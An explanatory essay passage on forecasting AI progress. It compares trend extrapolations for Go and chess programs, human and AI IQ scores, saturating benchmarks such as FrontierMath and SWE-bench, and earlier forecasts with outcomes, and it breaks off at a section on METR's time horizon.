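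AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Bowling's prediction was right, Coulom's was about eight years too late, and Yamashita's was a year too early. Superhuman Go came slightly later than expected from the steep trend up to 2011, and was early only compared with the slower progress in the years just before it.

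### Was AlphaGo a break in the trend?

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still "broke trends on Go performance". One could list many technical precursors, but they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. If he is right, a forecaster who sees only small advances in technique cannot conclude that ability will also advance in small steps.

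Brundage attributes much of the jump to hardware. Other Go programs ran on about 36 processors or fewer, though one by Facebook also used 64 graphics chips (GPUs). The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, and its rating was well over 3000. The smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one GPU, was rated about 2200, only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings, so AlphaGo gained a little over 100 points per doubling, much like the earlier programs.

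The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage extrapolated the relation between the program's GPU count and its rating to the longer thinking time of a real match and got about 3500, roughly Lee's level. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had also improved the program in the meantime, so the win doesn't show that hardware alone would have been enough.

Hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's strength. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and even with its tree search switched off, it outplayed the existing programs. Other programmers were also adopting neural networks, and both Zen and Facebook's program had improved quickly in the months before the announcement. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people working on a problem that others had tackled alone or in pairs. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was better than its rivals on equal hardware, but by much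 less than the headline comparison suggested.

The two views are compatible. A graph of rating against date shows a jump, much of which disappears when rating is plotted against computing power. But to predict a date from the second graph, a forecaster would have had to know how much DeepMind was going to spend, and when. About a year beforehand, game-AI specialists at a gathering had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. So the possibility was foreseeable, though the trendline contained no information about it.

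Big organisations had been involved in computer chess for years, so they could not surprise forecasters as they did in Go. AT&T's laboratory built Belle, Cray Blitz ran on a Cray supercomputer, and IBM hired most of the Deep Thought team. The chess record was also longer. Levy had 18 years of ratings in 1986, while the steady phase in Go ratings was less than ten years old when AlphaGo appeared. Earlier Go ratings were mostly guesses, because programs rarely entered human tournaments.

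New methods also mattered less in chess. Felten estimated that even AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program that taught itself chess, was only about 100 points above Stockfish, or two years of ordinary progress. In Go, one change of method had started the steady phase and another helped to end it. A forecaster in 2014 knew about the first change and had reason to allow for another by giving a much wider range of dates than the smooth line suggested.

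### What beating the champion meant for other abilities

Before Deep Blue, many people expected a computer chess champion to be a milestone for AI in general. Hsu and colleagues quoted Goethe's description of chess as "the touchstone of the intellect". After the first match with Kasparov, Campbell told Horgan that chess playing had no bearing on whether computers can think, and Chung-Jen Tan, the project's manager, said it was not AI at all.

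An Elo rating is a very good measure of how often a player wins at chess. It is some evidence of a person's other abilities only because people learn chess with the same memory, patience and planning that they use elsewhere. Deep Blue got its strength largely from chips that Hsu designed to search chess positions, which were no help with other tasks such as reading a newspaper. Chess also suits machines unusually well because both players see the whole board, the legal moves are definite and the result is beyond dispute. Faster search could therefore raise machines' ratings for forty years without comparable progress in tasks that lack these features.

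The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to draw a wider conclusion. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) had estimated the human brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, and by that estimate Deep Blue had about 3% of it. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with 3% efficiency, and took the match as support for the estimate. But no one had measured that efficiency, and 3% is the figure needed to make the estimate fit the match. If Deep Blue had needed three times the power, 9% might have seemed just as plausible. Chess was also unrepresentative of AI projects, because its prestige attracted computing power that others lacked, as Moravec noted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

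DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, argued that AlphaGo represented more general progress than Deep Blue because its techniques were general-purpose. Brundage partly agreed, but pointed out that AlphaGo contained some hand-made Go features and that its designers were experts in computer Go. Results on other tasks were better evidence of generality. By early 2016, programs using related learning methods were well above the human reference score on the typical Atari video game, which a forecaster could not have learned from Go ratings.

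## IQ scores: rising lines for humans and for AI models

An Elo rating measures skill at one game, but psychologists designed IQ tests to summarise how well people do on many kinds of mental task, so a trend in IQ looks more relevant to general intelligence. Average human scores rose for most of the twentieth century, and AI models' scores have risen far faster since 2024. Forecasters have extrapolated both trends.

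### How a rank becomes an IQ score

An IQ score is a person's rank in a reference population, converted to a position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The publisher gives the test to a sample of that population and works out what share p of the sample each number of right answers beats. Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, give the conversion as

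IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Suppose 27 right answers out of 35 beat 84% of the sample. On a bell curve, 84% of values lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so 27 right answers earn an IQ of 115. With a stronger sample, in which 27 right answers beat only half the people, the same performance would earn 100.

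| IQ | Share of people who score higher | One person in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2 |
| 115 | 16% | 6 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 145 | 0.13% | 740 |
| 160 | 0.003% | 32,000 |
| 175 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |
| 195 | 0.00000001% | 8 billion |

The formula produces a bell curve however the right answers are distributed. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. The procedure doesn't show that these two 15-point gains are equal gains in intelligence, so Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal.

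High scores are also based on data from very few people. In a sample of 2,000, about three should score above 145 and probably nobody above 160, so the test publisher has to extrapolate the highest scores. According to *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, IQ scales are unreliable beyond about 155, even with the extended scoring of the widely used Wechsler tests.

### Three points a decade

Publishers periodically replace the reference sample. They revised the Wechsler test for children, which dates from 1949, in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, and each time they set the middle score of the new sample to 100. A rise in the population's performance therefore shows up only when people take an old version of a test or researchers score new results against old norms.

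According to Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber*, the political scientist James Flynn reported in 1984 that American IQ scores had risen by 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. He found about the same rate in data from more than two dozen countries. Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* extends this "Flynn effect" forward and backward. By the end of this century, people would score nearly 30 points higher than we do, which is the difference between average intelligence and the top 2%. The average Briton of 1900 would have scored about 70 by 1990 standards. The psychologist David Hambrick calls this second result absurd, because a person with that score could not have followed the rules of cricket.

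Flynn concluded that people's minds had become more modern, without much gain in raw brainpower. Most of the rise came from two parts of the Wechsler test. In one, test-takers say what two things have in common, and in the other, they find the rule behind a set of geometric patterns. Arithmetic and vocabulary scores hardly moved. Flynn thought industrial society had given people practice in using abstract categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases. In the 1920s, the psychologist Alexander Luria told Russian peasants that bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow at the North Pole. When he asked what colour the bears there were, they replied that they had only seen brown bears.

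Psychologists can test more formally whether scores have kept their meaning. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the method with a simple model of a person's score on question i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the trait, such as reasoning ability, and λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on it. The baseline α_i is how easy the question is for the group apart from the trait, and ε_i is chance. The test has measurement invariance if people with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If a word in a vocabulary test goes out of use, α_i falls for younger people, and so do their scores, even if their ability is unchanged.

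In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues compared generations on five intelligence tests. They found that measurement invariance did not hold, so the gains can't be read simply as increases in the traits the tests are supposed to measure. This fits Flynn's interpretation and counts against both extrapolations, because a point gained in 1930 may not mean the same thing as a point gained in 1990.

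### The reversal in Norway

Average IQ scores also stopped rising in several countries. Norway has unusually good data, because nearly all its young men took the same kind of test at conscription. Bratsberg and Rogeberg's *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) covers men born between 1962 and 1991. According to Reason's summary, the average rose from 99.5 for those born in 1962 to 102.3 for 1975, then fell to 99.4 for 1989 and was 99.7 for 1991. Extending a straight line through the 1962 and 1975 averages gives 105.7 for 1991, six points too high.

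Some researchers suspected that less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Such a change would lower the national average, but after adjusting for birth order, it would not make a boy born in 1985 score worse than his own brother born in 1980. They found nearly the same trends within families as across them, with scores rising by 0.20 and 0.18 points a year respectively up to 1975, then falling by 0.33 and 0.34. Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, adds that brothers of low scorers were more likely to have no score on record in the later years, so the raw averages understate the decline. Because scores also fell within families, the cause must lie in the environment, but Rogeberg told Science Norway that they did not know which factors were responsible.

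Scientific American considered the Flynn effect unlikely to end this century. It quoted the psychologist Joseph Rodgers, who reasoned that there must be four or five main causes, any of which could keep scores rising if the others failed. That was a sensible reason to expect further gains, but Norwegian conscripts' scores had already been falling since the mid-1990s. In the United States, scores rose at the usual rate until at least 2014. Nobody understood the causes well enough to predict which countries would depart from the trend.

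It is unclear how much the Norwegians' abilities declined. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites research that attributes the decline in scores to outdated words in the vocabulary test and people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. A more recent Norwegian study of invariance, described in the same review, attributes the changes in scores more to shifts in the test's properties and to people specialising in different skills. Using the same test for many years doesn't make the scores fully comparable, because people's familiarity with its questions changes.

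### AI models take the test

Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, began giving AI models the Mensa Norway test in early 2024. It has 35 pattern puzzles, and anyone can take it online. OpenAI's GPT-4 did too badly to get a score when it had to read the images. Lott then described each puzzle in words, precisely enough for a blind person to draw it, and GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85. Lott's *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) also reports that each question is worth about three IQ points in that range.

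Later that year OpenAI's o1 got 25 right, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. At three IQ points per question, that is an IQ of about 120. Lott also wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline so developers could not train models on them. The later scores below come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* and ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

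| Date | Model | Mensa Norway | Unpublished questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | about 120 | – |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | – | 136 |

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable came second on the unpublished questions with 130.

Jaš and Gams fitted straight lines to each month's best scores between May 2024 and September 2025. Over those 16 months, the top score rose from about 80 to 140 on Mensa Norway and from about 70 to 125 on the unpublished questions. Extended by a year, the lines reach 170 and 145 in September 2026. A second method, which simulates random jumps around the trend, gave about 170 and 154 for late 2026.

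Progress was slower than the fitted lines predicted. The line for Mensa Norway reached 160 in May 2026, but the highest score in the table is GPT-5.4 Pro's 150. On the unpublished questions, the line reached 140 in June, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July. That forecast came close largely because the line was too low in September 2025, which offset its overly steep slope. It was at about 114 that month, when the best model already scored 125. The top score then rose by 11 points in ten months, or 1.1 a month, compared with 3.4 a month during the period Jaš and Gams studied.

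After o1's result, Lott had also projected that AI models would start to pass 140 in 2026. They did so on the Mensa Norway test in 2025, but still hadn't on the unpublished questions by July 2026.

### Public and unpublished questions

When o3 came out, it scored 136 on Mensa Norway and 116 on the unpublished questions. About one person in 120 scores at least 136, while about one in seven scores at least 116. The gap probably arose because the public puzzles and discussions of their answers were in the training data. Jaš and Gams see further signs of this in older models' relatively good scores on the public test and in the steeper fitted line for that test.

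The gap between the models' scores on published and unpublished questions doesn't exactly measure the effect of training, because the unpublished questions might be harder than their scoring assumes. Giving both sets to the same people would show whether they are. If people did equally well on both, the gap would have to come from the models.

The gap between scores on the public and unpublished tests affects forecasts most when it changes. A constant 20-point advantage on the public test raises the trendline without making it steeper, but a growing advantage makes progress look faster than it is. Even a constant gap changes the date when the trendline reaches a given score. AI models reached 136 on the public test in April 2025 and on the unpublished test 15 months later, in July 2026.

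Keeping questions secret also doesn't remove the effect of practice. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that models have seen many similar tests and the material people use to design them, far more of both than a person could memorise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that models trained on more data could score higher without becoming more intelligent if that data overlaps with the content of IQ tests. The Flynn effect gives some reason to worry about this, because pattern puzzles like Mensa Norway's were among the questions on which people improved most, while their scores in arithmetic and vocabulary hardly changed.

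### Does an AI model's IQ mean what a person's does?

A reasonable case for using these scores is that they put models in a sensible order, with newer and more expensive ones mostly ahead, and come with human norms, which many benchmarks lack. In May 2026 a new website placed more than 50 models on the IQ scale, and one commentator quoted in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* found it much easier to follow than "another giant leaderboard table". Sühr and colleagues, who want developers to stop giving human tests to AI, accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same.

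A reliable ranking of models supports the claim that GPT-5.6 reasons better than o3. The headline claim that GPT-5.6 is smarter than 99% of people also requires the score to mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Sühr and colleagues compare testing a model this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

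Lott's baseline for random guessing on the Mensa Norway test is an IQ of 63.5. In a person, that score would be evidence of an intellectual disability, but a program that picks letters at random gets it with no reasoning ability at all.

In people, IQ is informative because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short pattern test can indicate a much wider range of abilities. Bratsberg notes that high scorers also tend to get more education, earn more and have better health. Like IQ, Epoch's capabilities index condenses many AI benchmarks into one number, but AI models have more uneven abilities than people. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, describes research in which models did remarkably well on verbal reasoning but struggled with visual and numerical puzzles.

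A model's score could depend heavily on how the same puzzles were presented. In June 2025, TrackingAI listed o3 at 133 when given written descriptions of the Mensa Norway puzzles and at 86 when given the pictures. The gap has since narrowed. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 with descriptions and 135 with pictures, and GPT-5.6 scored 136 either way on the unpublished questions. The improvement on pictures shows that a rising line can reflect better vision as well as better reasoning.

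Testing for measurement invariance is the proper way to check the comparison, but it is hard to do. Sühr and colleagues found that invariance failed for a personality test, where language models' answers did not depend on the supposed traits in the way people's answers do. An equivalent check for IQ would need a representative sample of AI models, and it is unclear what that would be when thousands of published models are variants of a few originals. If invariance fails, an IQ score could understate a model's abilities as easily as overstate them. For example, GPT-4 could not be scored on the pictures, which would have been a poor guide to how well it could write.

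### "Smarter than all humans by year X"

If we ignore all this and extend the line, we can estimate when a model would be smarter than everyone alive. That means ranking first among about 8 billion people, which is an IQ of about 195. GPT-5.6 scored 59 points below that on the unpublished questions. A model would reach 195 in late 2027 at the rate Jaš and Gams observed up to September 2025 (about 41 points a year), or in early 2031 at the slower rate since then (about 13 points a year). Changes in average human scores, about 0.3 points a year in either direction, would hardly affect either date.

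The bigger problem is that nobody can measure an IQ of 195. To set the norm, a publisher would have to test nearly everyone in the world with questions hard enough to separate the best person from the second best. Mensa Norway's test has only 35 questions. If each question adds three IQ points across the whole scale, as it does near 85, a perfect score is about 151. Nearly 3 million people should be able to match or beat that, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a model was smarter than all of them. With a maximum of about 151, no model could have reached the 170 that Jaš and Gams projected for that test, however intelligent it was.

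## Benchmarks with a maximum score: forecasts and outcomes

The Mensa Norway test has a maximum score, and so do most AI benchmarks, because their results are percentages. A score of 30% that gains ten percentage points a year must stop rising within seven years, and one that doubles every year must stop within two.

Benchmarks also have a floor at 0%, where a model that nearly solves the tasks gets the same score as one that can't even start them. Designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, since an easy test would soon be useless. Scores therefore tend to stay near zero for a while, climb quickly, and then rise more slowly near the ceiling, the level above which the test can no longer distinguish between systems. A test is saturated when the leading models are close to its ceiling.

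Small gains near the maximum score are hard to interpret. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on two science benchmarks. The score rose from 94.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level questions, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on the newer Terminal-Bench Science. A forecaster who looked only at GPQA would think that models had almost stopped improving at science. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, had already declared GPQA saturated in May 2026, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*.

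### Fitting an S-curve

The usual remedy is to fit a logistic curve with its limit set at 100%. This amounts to fitting a straight line after converting each score p, written as a fraction, to its log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − m)

On a log-odds scale, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are equally spaced. A score that rises steadily from a low level on this scale rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again in percentage points, and it never passes 100%.

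The method works badly when all the scores are near the bottom, where the curve is nearly exponential:

S(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − m)) = (L × e^(−km)) × e^(kt)

Early scores determine k and the product in brackets, but not L and m separately. A curve that levels off at 100% and one that levels off at 50% can fit the early scores equally well. Setting L at 100% helps only if 100% is attainable. k also stays uncertain while models have solved only a few tasks.

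Both difficulties arose with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in its field several hours. The hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which Epoch kept 48 private. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best model, o4-mini, solved three problems (6.3%), while most leading models solved none. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, solved nine (19%). The table extends three curves through these two scores to September 2026.

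| Curve | Tier 4 score in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% |
| Exponential | 292% |
| Logistic, ceiling at 100% | 84% |
| Actual (GPT-6 Astra, on a revised set) | 97.6% |

The straight line was 48 points too low and doesn't reach 97.6% until December 2027. The exponential passes 100% in May 2026. The logistic curve did much better, but its forecast was sensitive to small changes in one model's score. If o4-mini had solved two problems instead of three, the logistic forecast would have been 94%, and if it had solved four, 70%. In July 2025 a forecaster had even less usable data, because a score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity and can't be plotted on that scale.

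Scores this low are also sensitive to testing conditions. Eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts in July 2025 ran into network errors, which Epoch generally marked as wrong answers, so its score of 2% (one problem) may be too low. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could produce per problem tenfold, because more and more models were reaching it.

The maximum achievable score was also uncertain. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). In June 2026 it released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. A model that got all the mathematics right might therefore have scored as little as 62% on the original Tier 4 set,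 depending on how many of the errors affected the expected answers. A logistic curve with a maximum of 62% passes through the same two scores and gives 57% for September 2026.

The revision makes it hard to tell how fast models improved. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Its successor GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of that increase probably came from correcting the problems.

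### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability p^20, which is 12% when p is 90% and 82% when p is 99%. The same improvement therefore measures nine points when single steps are graded and about 70 when whole tasks are.

In the next example, each generation of models makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

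| Generation | Mistakes per step | 20-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate falls by the same factor with each generation, but the completion rate hardly changes at first and then rises by about 24 points in each of two generations.

This arithmetic helps explain a dispute from the early 2020s. Researchers had noticed that as language models grew, their scores on some tasks stayed low and then jumped, and called the abilities "emergent". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps depended heavily on how researchers graded the tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument that a jump on one metric could be a smooth rise on another.

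The reply is right that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying skill. But the jump still matters to someone who needs the whole task done, since a 20-step calculation with one mistake is wrong. The smooth metric helps a forecaster only if somebody has been recording it. The formula p^20 is also a simplification, because a model that corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

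Giving partial credit is one way to detect progress too small to raise a score above the minimum. Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity competition tasks, divides its tasks into subtasks that can serve as checkpoints, although its usual score counts only complete solutions.

Letting models try repeatedly can also inform a forecast. In October 2025 Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on the easier FrontierMath tiers. A single run solved 29% of the problems, but GPT-5 solved 46% at least once. Including Epoch's existing runs from other models raised the share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that it would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. Epoch had also projected that the ordinary single-run score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The repeated runs made this projection look more believable, because models could get most of the way there by reliably solving problems they already solved occasionally.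 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on these tiers in mid-2026, after the corrections.

Repeated attempts can't always show whether a model is unable to solve a problem or just unlikely to. Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, without success. But a model with a 50% chance of getting each of ten steps right would solve a problem only once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need about 710 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. A small improvement at each step would make the model much more likely to solve such a problem, but wouldn't help with one that requires an idea the model never has.

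### Forecasts for early 2026

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three benchmarks that test AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. They first compared six forecasting methods. Two predicted a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a general rating and then converted it to a benchmark score. This rating was either a summary of results on several benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and pick the better one.

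The method they used in the end has two equations:

Elo = a + b × (release date)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + g × Elo)))

Substituting the first equation into the second gives a logistic curve in time, so the forecast has the same shape as a direct one. The two-step method is useful because Pimpale and colleagues could fit the second equation to all their models, while the direct method used only the few that had set records. It also helps that an Elo rating has no maximum of 100%.

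They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They split the models into four groups by release date, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For the leading models, the typical error was 12.5 percentage points when predicting scores directly from release date, 9.5 when using Elo as an intermediate step, and 8.2 when using the rating based on several benchmarks instead. They chose Elo despite its larger error because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating. The results were encouraging, but some of the test periods lasted only two months, compared with eleven for the real forecast, and none of the six benchmarks involved agents.

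A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions. With simple software that Pimpale and colleagues wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, but with the best public set-up it solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for their own set-up and the best public ones. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports a similar effect in a later model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

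The table compares these with the best scores at the end of 2025, as given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It also includes the median forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the beginning of that year. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts.

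| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Pimpale and colleagues: simple / best set-up | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 54% / 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% / 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 / – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

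For the best set-ups, the forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, progress was several times faster than predicted. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, and models had passed it a year earlier, though that result comes from only five of the seven problems. Their 95% interval included the earlier date but was wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033. The forecasts for simple set-ups on SWE-bench and Cybench can't be checked against these scores, because developers used better software to get them.

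The forecasts were still more accurate than assuming no change. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified while the survey was open, so assuming no further change would have missed by nine points. The same assumption would have missed by 47 points on Cybench and by about 0.5 on RE-Bench, where the trendline missed by 0.4.

Pimpale and colleagues had identified in advance the most likely reason their forecasts were too low. Most of the models in their data had improved through larger training runs, but o1, from late 2024, had also learned to reason at length before answering. They warned that this might make progress faster than their curves implied. As in Go, a new method sped up progress, and using logistic curves did not prevent the underestimates.

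The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Epoch estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are flawed, which shouldn't have held scores down to 81%. The models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so to score 87%, a single model would have had to solve every problem that any of them had solved. The gap soon narrowed. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% in about March 2026, and Claude Mythos scored 93.9% that year, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Built Its Strongest Model Yet, Then Blocked Public Access*.

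The maximum score on RE-Bench is an estimate. Pimpale and colleagues set their curve to level off at 1.67, Epoch calculates a maximum of 1.82, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* puts it at around 2.0. Some survey respondents predicted scores above Epoch's maximum, apparently without considering that scores had a limit.

### Forecasts by people

Earlier human forecasts were mostly too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the result was about 50%.

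A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
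| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Neither the individual participants nor the median of their forecasts beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend, either. The comparison covers all 38 questions with known answers, including some about weapons and climate technology. Many of these questions concerned quantities that change slowly and are easy to extrapolate, so the result is only weak evidence that the algorithm would have beaten the participants on AI benchmarks.

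By 2025, forecasts erred in both directions. The AI Digest survey's forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. In Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 12 forecasters made a similar overestimate on SWE-bench, expecting 89.3%. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, was also too high. It forecast 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

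Half the people in the survey expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were much more inclined to predict fast progress than the superforecasters of 2022. Their results therefore don't establish that people had learned to forecast AI. They did judge their own uncertainty well, since their 80% intervals contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

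Epoch attributes the survey's error on Cybench partly to respondents who called the benchmark hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. But extrapolating might not have helped much, since the trendline of Pimpale and colleagues gave 66%, only four points above the survey's median.

FrontierMath scores then surprised people again. In the first half of 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold thought the best Tier 4 score by the end of the year would most likely be between 60% and 80%. *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* shows a 4% chance of 90% or more. When GPT-5.4 Pro led the easier tiers with 50%, FrontierMath's team expected saturation "in the next year or two", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on the revised Tier 4, according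 to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### What a perfect score means

A good logistic forecast justifies claims about the score, such as a prediction that the best model will pass 90% on Tier 4 during 2026, but not claims about what a model with that score can do.

As with the public IQ puzzles, part of a high score may come from test questions in the training data. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, think this contributes to saturation alongside real improvement. There is some evidence against this for FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those, compared with 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that access helped.

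Even a score of 100%, achieved without cheating, shows only that a model can do the kind of task in the test. RE-Bench problems are well defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many activities at once. Epoch therefore warns that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't mean AI research can be automated. SWE-bench Verified checks whether code passes tests, but maintainers reject some of the code that passes.

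Tier 4 problems also have known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 important problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, it solved five in all.

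GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 is compatible with its 3% on the Erdős problems. Nobody had previously solved any of the 68 problems, so solving even two was a considerable achievement, and writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. But a forecaster who correctly predicted that Tier 4 would saturate could not have derived the 3% from that trendline. The other four models that Epoch tested on the Erdős problems scored zero, so the next forecast again has to start from scores near zero.

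## METR's time horizon: the length of task an AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times human experts on a set of tasks and estimates how long a task can get before an AI agent fails half the time. That length is the agent's time horizon, which in principle has no maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and reported that the leading models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the graph of that trend helped prompt calls to slow down AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

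Kwa and colleagues wanted to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). That is difficult with an ordinary benchmark because its scores have a floor and a ceiling.

### How METR measures a time horizon

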